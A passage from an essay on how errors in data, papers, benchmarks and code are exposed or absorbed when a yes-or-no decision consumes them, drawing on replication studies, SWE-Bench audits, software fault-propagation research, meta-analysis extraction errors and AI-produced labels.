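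The need to decide gave Amgen a reason to check findings, and the checks exposed the errors. Its scientists learned that a finding was shaky because they ran experiments before the company committed itself. If they had just read the paper and voted yes, they might not have found out for many years, since trials of cancer drugs are mostly judged by how long patients survive. Begley and Ellis report that some of the irreproducible work did lead to a series of clinical studies.

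The failed experiments also did not show why they had failed. The original result could have been a fluke, the researchers could have published only the experiments that suited them, or Amgen could have made a mistake. Begley and Ellis found likely causes by looking at how researchers had done the original studies. In the studies that held up, researchers had paid close attention to controls, materials and their own biases, and had described the complete data set. In the others, the people analysing the data often knew which samples had received the treatment, and papers frequently presented the results of a single experiment.

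New uses can also expose omissions, but only if they require the missing information, as a later project shows. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. The team managed to repeat only 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because data were missing. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effect and plan a repeat large enough to detect it were publicly available for only four of the 193 experiments. Someone could read a paper to the end without these data, but would notice they were missing when deciding how many mice to order.

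### Bug reports as exam questions

A more recent case comes from software, where the new use is a pass-or-fail test. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used in its study of maintainers. Both take tasks from real software projects and grade models' code with automated tests. People wrote the original problem descriptions, code and tests, mostly for one another.

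Careful reading had not removed all the errors from the earlier benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped check it, with three reviewing each task, and Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too.

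OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how the audit worked. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran tests and examined the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five experienced engineers assessed each task, forming their own view before seeing any of the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

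The audit found four main kinds of defect. The examples below are invented, and all concern a task to add a way to export a report as a spreadsheet.

| Defect | Example | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call a function by a name that the task never mentions | Sound solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require a row of totals that nobody asked for | Solutions that do everything in the prompt fail |
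| Low-coverage tests | The tests check that a file appears but ignore what is in it | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt asks for the newest entries first, but the tests require the oldest first | Solutions that follow the prompt fail |

Most of these defects would have caused little trouble in the original projects. A contributor who did not know what to call a function could ask, and OpenAI notes that descriptions and code often emerged from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Programmers also wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, so a test could rely on a function name used in that change. The benchmark kept these tests but left out the conversations in which a contributor could have asked which name to use.

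As at Amgen, failures revealed a problem and inspection identified the cause. A failed result looks the same whether the model wrote bad code or the test required a name the model had no way of knowing. OpenAI could tell the two apart only by having engineers and AI agents compare the prompt, the tests and the attempt.

Low-coverage tests are harder to find because they produce passes, and people seldom investigate a pass. Some of the faulty changes that METR's maintainers rejected presumably passed because of low coverage. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based review, the largest difference between the two reviews. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so the total excludes defects in any task the filter didn't flag. However, the engineers saw no unflagged tasks for comparison, which may have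 made them more likely to find fault.

A defective task does not always lead to a wrong grade. Within eight months, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may be undeserved because the tests had low coverage. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or reproduced the published solution from memory. Whether a defect shows therefore depends partly on which model is tested.

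### Strict and tolerant consumers

The contributor who asks about a wrong function name is more tolerant than the grader that fails it. Internet engineers have argued about how much software should tolerate since 1980. That year Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what their software sends and liberal in what it accepts, which became known as the robustness principle. It was appealing because different people's programs interpret a standard slightly differently, and if every program rejected anything unusual, few could communicate.

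In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, Martin Thomson and David Schinazi set out the case against tolerating malformed input. If one program sends slightly malformed messages and the receiving program works out what they probably mean, nothing breaks, so the sender's programmer never learns of the fault. More software comes to depend on the malformed version. Eventually somebody writes a new program that follows the standard exactly, finds that it cannot communicate with the others, and has to copy the workaround. By then the fault is effectively part of the standard. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that people actively maintain their standards, and they see a role for software that fails visibly when it receives something wrong.

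People often tolerate faulty data too. A reader who silently takes "51 of 68" as 17 is acting like a program that accepts faulty input. Even people who notice an error may leave it to somebody else. The data quality blogger Jim Harris writes in *Data Quality and the Bystander Effect* that, in his experience, most people in a company behave like bystanders, who are less likely to see bad data as a problem or as their own responsibility.

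A consumer can make yes-or-no decisions without being strict about its input. The drug-approval rule has to answer yes or no, but it accepts any numbers from which it can calculate a ratio, so it can turn an error in the data into an ordinary-looking answer. A strict version could reject the data instead of answering if, for example, the numbers of people with and without a heart attack did not add up to the size of the group. That check would catch many typing errors and identify the row responsible, but it would miss a swap of the two columns, because 51 and 17 add up to 68 in either order.

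SWE-Bench Pro shows that a test can be too strict. A test that requires one specific function name will reject good work that uses another. Someone has to investigate each rejection, and if most turn out to be false alarms, people may stop investigating.

### Error or mismatch

One objection to all these cases is that a new use may reveal only that the data had a different original purpose. The test that relied on a function name worked in the project it came from, and rounded times may be good enough for treating patients. Calling these errors would make the second premise too easy to satisfy, since almost any artifact will fail when put to a sufficiently unsuitable use.

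The definition of quality as fitness for use does not help here, because it counts every mismatch as poor quality. Malcolm Chisholm thinks the definition is inappropriate for this sort of reason, in a column that Harris discusses in *Data and its Relationships with Quality*. Chisholm starts from the idea that data represent a thing, an event or a concept. Wang and Strong describe a similar theoretical approach, in which data are deficient if they give a different picture of the world than direct observation would. Orr's definition is also close to this, even though he cared so much about use.

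That suggests a two-step test. The first step is to write down what the artifact asserts, in terms its maker would have accepted before the new use. The second is to check that assertion against the source or the thing it describes. If the assertion is false, the artifact contains an error. If it is true and the new consumer still goes wrong, the problem is a mismatch. Sometimes nobody can complete the first step because the maker never defined what the entry meant. The artifact then has a documentation gap that anyone who reuses it will need to fill.

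In the medical records, each diagnosis code may have been correct under the rules of its year, so the apparent rise in heart attacks came from a mismatch. A problem list that omits a patient's diabetes contains an error, because it also misleads the next doctor who treats her. In the benchmark, a test that relies on an unstated function name is usually a mismatch, but a test that accepts an empty spreadsheet is an error, because the project's maintainers would not have wanted that either.

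The cancer papers are harder to classify. Begley and Ellis counted a paper as "non-reproduced" if its findings were not robust enough to drive a drug programme, and Amgen tested the findings in additional cell lines or animals. A paper could be right about the one cell line it studied and still be among the 47 failures. The failure was a mismatch if the paper claimed only that much, but the paper was wrong if it claimed to have found a general way to attack a cancer. Bayer's experience suggests that mismatches were not the only problem, because inconsistencies also appeared when its scientists copied the published procedure exactly.

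The AI-written table of trials contains examples of both problems. Entering 51 people with headaches when there were 17 is an error under any sensible definition. But in the trial where 80 people joined the caffeine group and only 68 had their headaches recorded, whether 80 is correct depends on what the column is meant to count. If it counts everyone who joined, 80 is correct and the approval rule is using the wrong column. If it counts people whose outcome was measured, 80 is an error. If the heading is just "patients", neither the doctor nor the rule can settle the matter. The person who asked for the table could have prevented the dispute by defining the column before the AI filled it in.

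## How errors are absorbed before they reach a yes-or-no output

A clear definition of a column determines which number belongs in it, but entering the wrong number may not change the decision. For example, when the AI system entered 80 patients instead of 68 in the headache trial, the approval rule still rejected the drug. This is an absorbed error, meaning an error in the input that does not change the consumer's output.

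Software testers have studied absorbed errors for more than forty years, because a program with a bug often gives the right answer and passes its test. Their work supplies the main theoretical objection to the second premise. A yes-or-no output can hold very little of the information that went into it, so many errors may never reach it.

### Four steps from fault to failure

Jeffrey Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described a way to estimate how a piece of code affects what a program does. The name stands for propagation, infection and execution, which have to happen in the opposite order before a fault causes a wrong output. Researchers later added a fourth step, revealability. For an AI system that sometimes copies from the wrong column of a trial report, the steps are as follows:

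1. **Execution.** The fault has to come into play. If the system confuses two columns only when a report prints them side by side, it will read other reports correctly.
2. **Infection.** The fault has to make something wrong. If exactly 34 of 68 patients had a headache, the neighbouring column also contains 34, and the system enters the right number by luck.
3. **Propagation.** The wrong number has to change the output, which here means turning a rejection into an approval or the reverse.
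4. **Revealability.** Somebody, or some test, has to look at the part of the output that is wrong.

Suppose the rule judges one trial at a time, and the chances of the four steps are 50%, 80%, 30% and 50%. (These figures are invented.) The fault then comes to light in

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06,

or 6% of trials, although none of the four chances is below 30%. The earlier formula *f* × *r* × *t* starts from an error that is already in the table, so *f* covers only propagation, while *r* is close to revealability.

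Multiplying the chances works only if each one describes the cases that got through the step before. Suppose a fault corrupts a program's data on half of all inputs, and half of all random changes to the data at that point reach the output. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that the fault affects the output, but the real chance could be anything from 0% to 50%, because the rest of the program may use all of the data this fault corrupts or none of it. Voas's doctoral thesis, *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (1990), covers the calculation both with and without assuming independence.

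Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, explain how to estimate the first three chances without knowing of any real fault. To estimate execution, they run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches a given line. To estimate infection, they alter the line slightly and count how often this changes the program's data. In their example, the altered line produces different data 345 of the 1,000 times it runs, which gives an estimate of 0.345. To estimate propagation, they pause the program just after the line, replace one value with a random one, resume the program and check whether the output changes.

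This procedure needs no oracle, because it compares the program only with disturbed versions of itself. Someone could test the approval rule the same way by changing entries in the table at random and counting how often the decision flips. That would estimate *f* even if no one knew whether the original table was correct.

Testers have two terms for faults that don't show in the output. Coincidental correctness means that a program runs a fault and still gives the right output. Failed error propagation is the narrower case in which the fault makes the program's data wrong but the output is still right. Patel, Hierons and Clark explain in *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (2022) that coincidental correctness can result from a failure of either infection (the fault making the data wrong) or propagation (the wrong data affecting the output). The lucky 34 of 68 is coincidental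 correctness with no error to absorb, while the 80 that should have been 68 is failed error propagation.

### A fault that a yes-or-no answer hides

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a program a few lines long. The program takes a whole number and should add 2 to it, but the faulty version multiplies it by 3 instead. If the result is above zero, the program divides it by 4 and keeps only the remainder. Otherwise, it adds 1. It then returns the result.

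Given the input 5, the correct program gets 7 and the faulty one gets 15. Both programs then return the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 3 in each case, so the error doesn't reach the output. Given 4, the correct program gets 6 and returns 2, while the faulty one gets 12 and returns 0. A test that checks for 2 will expose the fault.

Jahangirova and colleagues then change the program so that it reports only whether the final number is at least zero. Both 2 and 0 meet that condition, so both versions answer yes, and the test that exposed the fault now passes.

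| Input | Correct number | Faulty number | Correct answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −2 | 1 | −5 | Yes | No |
| −6 | −3 | −17 | No | No |

For the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10, the faulty program returns 16 wrong numbers, but its yes-or-no version gives only three wrong answers, at −3, −2 and −1. No input outside this range gives a wrong yes-or-no answer. All three failing inputs lie just above the point where the correct program switches from no to yes. A tester who knew that point could expose the fault with a single input, but one who picked inputs at random from a wide range would almost certainly miss it.

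### Seven bits out of eight

In the example, the correct number and the wrong one end up as the same output. Clark and Hierons (2011), in *Squeeziness*, call this a collision, and they measure how much a function invites collisions by how much information it destroys. For a function *f* (here a calculation, not the chance of a flip), the squeeziness is

*S*(*f*) = *H*(*I*) − *H*(*O*).

*H*(*I*) is the entropy of the input and *H*(*O*) is the entropy of the output. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the probabilities *p* of a quantity's possible values, or log₂ *n* when there are *n* equally likely values.

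An input with 256 equally likely values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 255, has an entropy of log₂ 256, or 8 bits. A rule that returns yes for half of those values and no for the rest has an output entropy of 1 bit, so it destroys 7 of the 8 bits. An uneven split destroys more. If the rule returns yes for only one of the 256 values, its output has an entropy of about 0.04 bits, because the answer is nearly always no.

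The larger the input, the larger the share of its information that a yes-or-no rule loses. If each of the 800 numbers in the drug table carried 5 bits of independent information, the table would hold 4,000 bits, and the approval rule would return at most one. Clark, Hierons and Patel, in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, argue that the plain measure is unsuitable for comparing programs with different inputs, and propose a normalised version that gives the proportion of the entropy a program loses.

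Squeeziness predicts reasonably well which programs absorb errors. Patel and colleagues planted faults in 18 small C programs, ran 5,000 random inputs through each, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between squeeziness and the rate of failed error propagation. In *An Analysis of the Relationship between Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation*, Clark reports correlations of 0.70 and 0.96 for two related measures, based on 20 programs and 7,140,000 test cases.

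How many errors a rule will catch depends on which values get the same answer, as well as on how many bits are lost. The table below compares three yes-or-no rules for a whole number from 0 to 255. It has one column of percentages for a wrong value that could be anything and another for a value that is one too high.

| Rule | Bits lost, out of 8 | Random wrong value flips the answer | Value one too high flips the answer |
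|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 128 or more? | 7.00 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Is it 255? | 7.96 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Is it even? | 7.00 | 50% | 100% |

Asking whether the number is 128 or more discards exactly as much information as asking whether it is even, and both rules catch half of the wild errors. But the cut-off rule misses nearly every error of one unit, because a number and its neighbour almost always fall on the same side of 128. The even-number rule catches every error of one unit, though it misses every error of two. The objection about information loss is therefore strongest when errors are small and the rule sorts values into high and low, as the approval rule does.

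### Real faults in Java programs

Jahangirova and colleagues also measured how often the errors caused by real faults disappear. They used Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six open-source Java projects, and kept the 386 whose fix changed a method (a named block of code that does one job). They ran the faulty and fixed versions of each method on the same inputs and compared the variables' values at matching points. This showed whether the fault had produced a wrong value and, if so, whether the error had vanished before the method finished.

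A test generator produced up to about 1,000 runs for each method, all aimed at the faulty lines. It succeeded for 329 of 459 methods, producing 258,372 runs in total. In 53.8% of the runs, the fault changed something visible outside the method. In the rest, the faulty code ran without making any variable wrong. No run had an error that arose and then disappeared, so the rate of failed error propagation was 0%.

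The result was different for artificial faults. The team planted 1,125 of them with a tool that makes small changes to code, and 3.7% of the runs produced an error that never left the method.

The team had to drop five of the six projects to study whole programs, because those five are libraries that other programs call. That left 132 bugs in Closure Compiler, a tool that shortens JavaScript files. Thousands of files from popular projects triggered only 22 of these bugs, in 528 runs. In 60 of those runs (11.4%), an error arose but the output file was identical to the one from the fixed version. Only four bugs showed this effect, and one of them accounts for 41 of the 60 runs, so a different set of files could have produced a very different percentage.

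The researchers then looked for reasons in the code. In 35% of the methods, the fix changed what the method returned or added a condition that made it return early, so no later steps in the method could hide an error. In another 13% of the bugs, any error would pass through the remaining steps to the output. The researchers suspect that Java's style of splitting work into many small methods also helps errors reach the output, because each method does too little to lose much information.

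These results seem encouraging for the second premise, but they are weak evidence about consumers that return only a yes or a no. The researchers gave no separate figures for the methods in the collection that return only true or false. For every method, they counted any difference in its returned value or in other data visible to the rest of the program. For Closure Compiler, they compared entire files, so one changed character counted as a difference. A consumer that reduced the same file to a yes or a no would presumably have absorbed many more errors.

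### Why the rates range from 0% to 97%

Ordinary software tests are closer to the approval rule, because each one passes or fails. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) used the same collection of bugs but ran the tests that the projects' programmers had written. A small check added next to each bug recorded whether the bug had produced a wrong value. When it had, 930 tests failed and 35,466 passed, so the tests absorbed about 97% of the errors. Without Closure Compiler, the project that supplied most of the tests, they absorbed 88%.

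Much of the gap between 0% and 97% comes from what each study counted as an output. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method with the fixed version, whereas a programmer's test checks a few chosen facts. *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives an example. A customer has 10 in her wallet, pays a monthly fee of 10 and should become an active member, but a fault cancels the membership as soon as the wallet reaches zero. The test checks only that the payment went through and that the wallet is empty, so it passes even though the membership is wrong.

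Du and colleagues traced more than 40,000 artificial faults through 1.1 million test runs in ten open-source projects. Depending on the project, the fault caused an error in 64.3% to 94.1% of runs, and in 84.9% to 92.6% of those runs the error was still present when the test finished. The tests often failed to detect these remaining errors, so more errors were missed at this last step than disappeared earlier.

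Errors are also more likely to be absorbed when they occur further from the output. Abou Assi and colleagues found more silent errors in tests that ran more methods. Closure Compiler's tests ran 734 methods on average, compared with nine for the project with the simplest tests. In a smaller experiment with nine faulty versions of two other programs, all 464 silent errors disappeared after leaving the function that contained the fault. This agrees with Jahangirova and colleagues' finding that 0% of errors were absorbed inside single methods.

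The choice of inputs probably adds to the gap. Jahangirova and colleagues generated inputs specifically to run the faulty lines, while the projects' tests were mostly written for other purposes. Programmers also tend to add a test for a bug after they find it, so the older tests in such a collection are often ones that had already missed the bug.

Jahangirova and colleagues report that earlier studies found rates from 7.4% to 78%, but some of those rates cover coincidental correctness in general and others cover only failed error propagation. Masri and colleagues, who worked with 148 planted faults, reported 56.4% for coincidental correctness and 15.7% for failed error propagation. The 78% comes from 12 real faults in a single 1,000-line C program, and half of the earlier studies used the same set of small test programs.

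No single rate from this research therefore applies to AI-written tables, but the general pattern does. More errors disappear when the output is further from the fault and when the check covers less of that output. A single yes or no at the end of a long calculation has both problems. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking the intermediate steps when testing a whole program, and Voas and Miller advise programmers to let each part of a program return more of its internal data. For the drug table, that could mean printing each trial's risk ratio next to the verdict.

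### How close the value has to be to the cut-off

For a rule with a cut-off, a short calculation gives the chance of a flip. Suppose the rule answers yes when a value is at least *c*. The correct value is *X*, and an error adds *e* to it. The answer changes from no to yes only if the cut-off lies between the two values, so that *X* is below *c* and *X* + *e* is not:

*P*(flip) = *P*(*c* − *e* ≤ *X* < *c*).

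This is the probability that the correct value falls in a strip of width *e* just below the cut-off. If the strip is narrow, the probability is roughly its width multiplied by *g*(*c*), the density of correct values at the cut-off (how thickly they cluster there). An error that lowers the value works the same way, with the strip just above the cut-off. For errors of varying size and direction that do not depend on the correct value,

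*P*(flip) ≈ *g*(*c*) × average size of the error.

Suppose the correct values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cut-off is 50. An error that adds 3 points flips the decision only when the correct value is between 47 and 50, which happens 3% of the time. If the consumer reported the value itself, the error would change the output every time.

The spread of the values can raise or lower this figure. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off at the centre, where values are most common, catches about 12% of the 3-point errors, while one two standard deviations away catches about 2%. Decisions that are usually close therefore expose more small errors. But if nearly every case is close, the output will also flip for harmless reasons, such as a different way of rounding.

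*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case in which an AI agent rewrites the part of a billing program that decides whether a date falls within a billing period. The new version wrongly excludes the period's last day. The agent's tests all pass because they use dates in the middle of the month. For a March billing period, a test with a randomly chosen date from that month would have a 1 in 31 chance (about 3%) of exposing the fault, while a test on March 31 would always expose it. Voas and Miller likewise recommend extra testing at boundaries for operations that tend to hide faults.

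When a decision rests on many numbers, an error in one of them also has less effect on the result that is compared with the cut-off. The approval rule pools 200 trials. Suppose it averages the logarithms of their risk ratios with equal weights (meta-analysts usually average logarithms too, but with unequal weights). Copying the wrong column in the headache trial cuts that trial's ratio by about half. This is enough to flip a decision based on that trial alone, but it lowers the pooled ratio by less than 0.4%. The error turns a rejection into an approval only if the correct pooled ratio is between 0.9 and about 0.903. If the correct pooled ratios for different drugs were spread evenly from 0.7 to 1.1, this would happen for fewer than 1% of the drugs.

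If the AI system instead made an equally large mistake in the same direction in 20 of the 200 trials, the pooled ratio would fall by about 7%, and any drug with a correct ratio between 0.9 and about 0.966 would wrongly pass. Under the same assumptions, 17% of drugs fall in that range. A pooled decision is therefore better at exposing repeated errors than isolated ones. This matters for AI-produced work because a system that misreads one kind of table may misread it in every report that uses the same layout.

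### Ten cut-offs instead of one

Checking the same value against several cut-offs catches more errors. Suppose ten rules have cut-offs at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Each has a 3% chance of catching a 3-point error. Because the cut-offs are 10 points apart, the error cannot cross two at once, so the chances add up to 30%. In general, evenly spaced cut-offs catch a share of small errors roughly equal to the size of the error divided by the gap between cut-offs. Catching practically every 3-point error would take about 33 cut-offs.

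The spacing between cut-offs is essential. Ten rules with the same cut-off still catch only 3%, since they all flip together. If the cut-offs are one point apart, from 46 to 55, the strips below them overlap and the rules catch 12%. Ten hospital committees applying the same standard to the drug would also flip together, however independent they were, if they all worked from the same table and made no mistakes of their own.

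Ten yes-or-no answers at spaced cut-offs also roughly measure the value by placing it in one of 11 bands. Their combined entropy is about 3.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single cut-off at 50. The total is far below 10 bits because the answers overlap. For example, a value above 75 is also above 65. Most of the gain therefore comes from making whatever uses the value give a graded output instead of a yes-or-no one.

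Questions about different parts of the artifact can catch errors that extra cut-offs would miss. If all ten rules tested only the risk ratio, they would miss a wrong publication date in the table. Each extra question needs its own oracle.

An absorbed error may also matter later. If a regulator lowered the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8, a mistake that had not affected the old decision could flip the new one, even with the table unchanged. Jahangirova and colleagues compare faults of this kind to unexploded mines.

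### When a yes or a no beats a number

If a program computes its yes or no from a number, the answer cannot change unless the number does. Comparing the number exactly with the correct value therefore catches every error that checking the decision would catch. People seldom make that exact comparison, so checking the decision may catch errors they would otherwise miss.

Suppose a reviewer checks values on the scale from 0 to 100 against a reliable second source, and ignores any difference of less than 5 points as too small to matter. Someone else checks only whether the yes-or-no answers match those that the second source would give. For values spread evenly over the scale, they would catch the following shares of the errors:

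| Size of error | Reviewer who ignores differences under 5 | One cut-off at 50 | Ten spaced cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 points | 0% | 3% | 30% |
| 10 points | 100% | 10% | 95% |
| 30 points | 100% | 30% | 95% |

(The ten cut-offs miss some of the large errors because those push the value off the end of the scale without crossing anything.)

The single cut-off does better than this reviewer only on errors that the reviewer would dismiss, and it catches very few of those. It can catch them because even a small error changes the decision if it moves the result across the cut-off. A doctor who expected a pooled risk ratio of 0.902 and saw 0.899 would probably ignore the difference, but the rule would approve the drug instead of rejecting it. The reviewer who sees the number does far better on errors of 10 or 30 points, which are more likely to mislead people.

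A yes-or-no check can be much more sensitive if it tests an exact relation instead of whether a value is high or low. For example, checking whether the numbers of people with and without a heart attack add up to the size of the group will expose an error of even one person in any of these figures, as long as the other two are right. Whether to approve the drug is also a yes-or-no decision, but an error may not change it if the error is small or the result is far from the cut-off.

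## How often wrong inputs change a conclusion

Medical researchers have measured how often wrong inputs change a real yes-or-no answer. A meta-analysis, like the approval rule, pools the results of several trials, and readers usually take two yes-or-no answers from it. One is the direction of the effect, meaning whether the treatment does better or worse than the alternative. The other is whether the result is statistically significant, which by convention means that a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatment made no difference. Anyone with the original trial reports can correct the data, repeat the calculation and see whether either answer changes.

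### Copying errors in reviews of side effects

In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked the numbers in reviews of side effects published between 2015 and 2020 against the original publications, a trial registry and drug companies' websites.

| Level | Number checked | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10,386 | 17.0% |
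| Meta-analyses | 829 | 66.8% |
| Reviews | 201 | 85.1% |

People had produced this data. In 83% of the reviews, the authors stated that two people had extracted it, but this made no clear difference to the chance of an error. About half of the errors were wrong numbers. In a meta-analysis of heart failure, for example, reviewers entered 482 cases for a trial that had reported 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of its toxicity, so the mistake was much like copying from the wrong column of the headache table.

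Xu and colleagues then recalculated 288 of the faulty meta-analyses with corrected data, using the original reviewers' methods.

| Effect of correcting the data | Meta-analyses | Share of the 288 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate changed by 20% or more | 37 | 12.8% |
| Estimate changed by 50% or more | 13 | 4.5% |
| Statistical significance changed | 19 | 6.6% |
| Direction changed | 10 | 3.5% |

All 288 contained at least one error, but roughly nine in ten gave the same two answers after correction. Some of the changes mattered little. One risk ratio went from 0.92 to 1.11, which reversed its direction, but neither figure was significant, so a careful reader would have called the evidence inconclusive both times. A more important correction reduced a significant odds ratio of 3.82 to a non-significant 0.93, which eliminated an apparent near-quadrupling of the odds of a side effect.

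These rates leave out 266 of the 554 meta-analyses with errors. Each of the 266 included a number that nobody could trace to a source, so Xu and colleagues had no correct value to use in a recalculation. For example, one review recorded heart failure in nine people in one group of a trial and 17 in the other, but the trial had reported only 14 cardiac events of any kind. Leaving these meta-analyses out may make errors look less harmful than they are, since meta-analyses with several types of error changed more after correction than those with one.

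Small errors are unusually likely to change conclusions about side effects, because serious side effects are rare. If two people die in one group of a trial and one person dies in another group of the same size, misreading the two as a one lowers the risk ratio from 2 to 1. An error of one in a count of several hundred would hardly change the ratio.

### Other attempts to repeat the calculation

Older studies also found many errors and mostly small effects on conclusions. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviewed six of them. The most reassuring was a 2005 study in which a statistician checked a set of Cochrane reviews and found errors in half. Every error changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. The study gave no figures for this last point, and a conclusion written in prose,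 such as "the drug may help", is compatible with a wide range of numbers, so it can stay the same despite errors that would change a decision based on a fixed cut-off.

Another study compared three reviews that had taken data from the same eight trials. The error rate ranged from 8% to 42%, depending on the review and the outcome, but the pooled risk ratios differed by only 0.01 to 0.05. For one outcome, the correct ratio was 0.85, and the other two reviews reported 0.87 and 0.80. All three ratios are below the approval rule's cut-off of 0.9, so the decision would have been yes in each case.

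The estimates themselves are less robust. In a 2007 study of outcomes measured on a scale, researchers recalculated ten meta-analyses that each contained a faulty trial and found that seven of the pooled results were wrong by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Mathes and colleagues conclude that extraction errors are common but seem to have only a moderate effect on results and conclusions.

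Choosing the wrong trials may distort a review's results more than copying the wrong numbers. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2010 study of treatments for irritable bowel syndrome in which reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials, wrongly included 35 and made 80 extraction errors. Correcting everything reversed the statistical significance of four of the 16 meta-analyses.

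Hamilton and colleagues also repeated ten meta-analyses without knowing the original results. In eight, the estimate or confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%, but only one differed in direction or significance, because the repeat team had wrongly left out a trial. After the team corrected its own mistakes, five still differed by more than 10% and none gave a different yes-or-no answer. The sample was small, and the team had chosen unusually well-reported reviews.

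### Removing retracted trials

Copying errors usually affect part of a trial's results, but when a journal retracts a trial, often because of problems with its data, the whole result becomes suspect. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), known as the VITALITY study, identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 reviews that had pooled some of them. Recalculating 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials changed the significance of the result in 16.0%, its direction in 8.4%, and at least one of the two in 20.6%.

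These rates are more than twice those for copying errors, but removing a trial is different from correcting it. It also removes patients, and a result can lose its significance simply because less data remains. About a quarter of the meta-analyses contained trials that journals had retracted for reasons other than data problems. Significance changed in 16.0% of those, compared with 15.7% where the data were in doubt. The results may therefore reveal as much about how heavily these conclusions leaned on a single trial as about how wrong the trials were. (In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence at all.)

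A change in direction was also more likely in smaller meta-analyses. The odds were 2.6 times as high for those with ten trials as for those with 20 or more. A table of 200 trials should be much less sensitive to one bad trial, in line with the earlier calculation for the approval rule.

The VITALITY study also traced the most seriously distorted results into medical guidelines, whose writers have to recommend for or against a treatment. Evidence from 68 affected reviews appeared in 157 guideline documents. For instance, a 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility advised against offering aromatase inhibitors alone, on the grounds that these drugs had no benefit over an older one, clomiphene. It drew on a review in which one comparison showed no clear difference between the two treatments in the number of egg-bearing follicles. Excluding a retracted trial changed that result to a small but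 significant difference.

That difference might not have changed the recommendation, and not every guideline used an affected result. An anaesthesia guideline cited a review in which 16 of the 19 trials behind one comparison had been retracted, but the guideline did not use that comparison. Still, the guideline writers had to commit to a recommendation, and doing so did not expose the bad trials. Journals initiated 85% of the retractions.

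### Conclusions from AI-written labels

AI-made data has led to wrong conclusions much more often, at least when the data consists of labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. The models produced 13 million labels, such as whether a sentence from a British party manifesto leans left or right on economics.

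The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The result of each test was a significant difference in one direction, a significant difference in the other, or no significant difference. The table shows how often the models' labels led to a different result from the human labels.

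| Source of labels | Found a difference that was not there | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, and the smallest models did little better than random labels. The risk varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology.

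Some of these disagreements are less serious than "wrong conclusion" implies. When the human labels give a p-value of 0.049, changing a few labels is enough to make the result non-significant, and a fresh sample of texts might do the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained frequent well away from it. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. The models they used date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably label more accurately, and in the study more accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions.

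The gap between 31.2% and the 6.6% for copying errors doesn't measure how much worse AI is than people, because the tasks are different. Copying errors can be small, such as a count that is off by one, whereas a wrong yes-or-no label is always completely wrong. The two studies also tested different kinds of hypotheses. But a language model can also repeat one misunderstanding throughout the data.

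### Scattered and systematic errors

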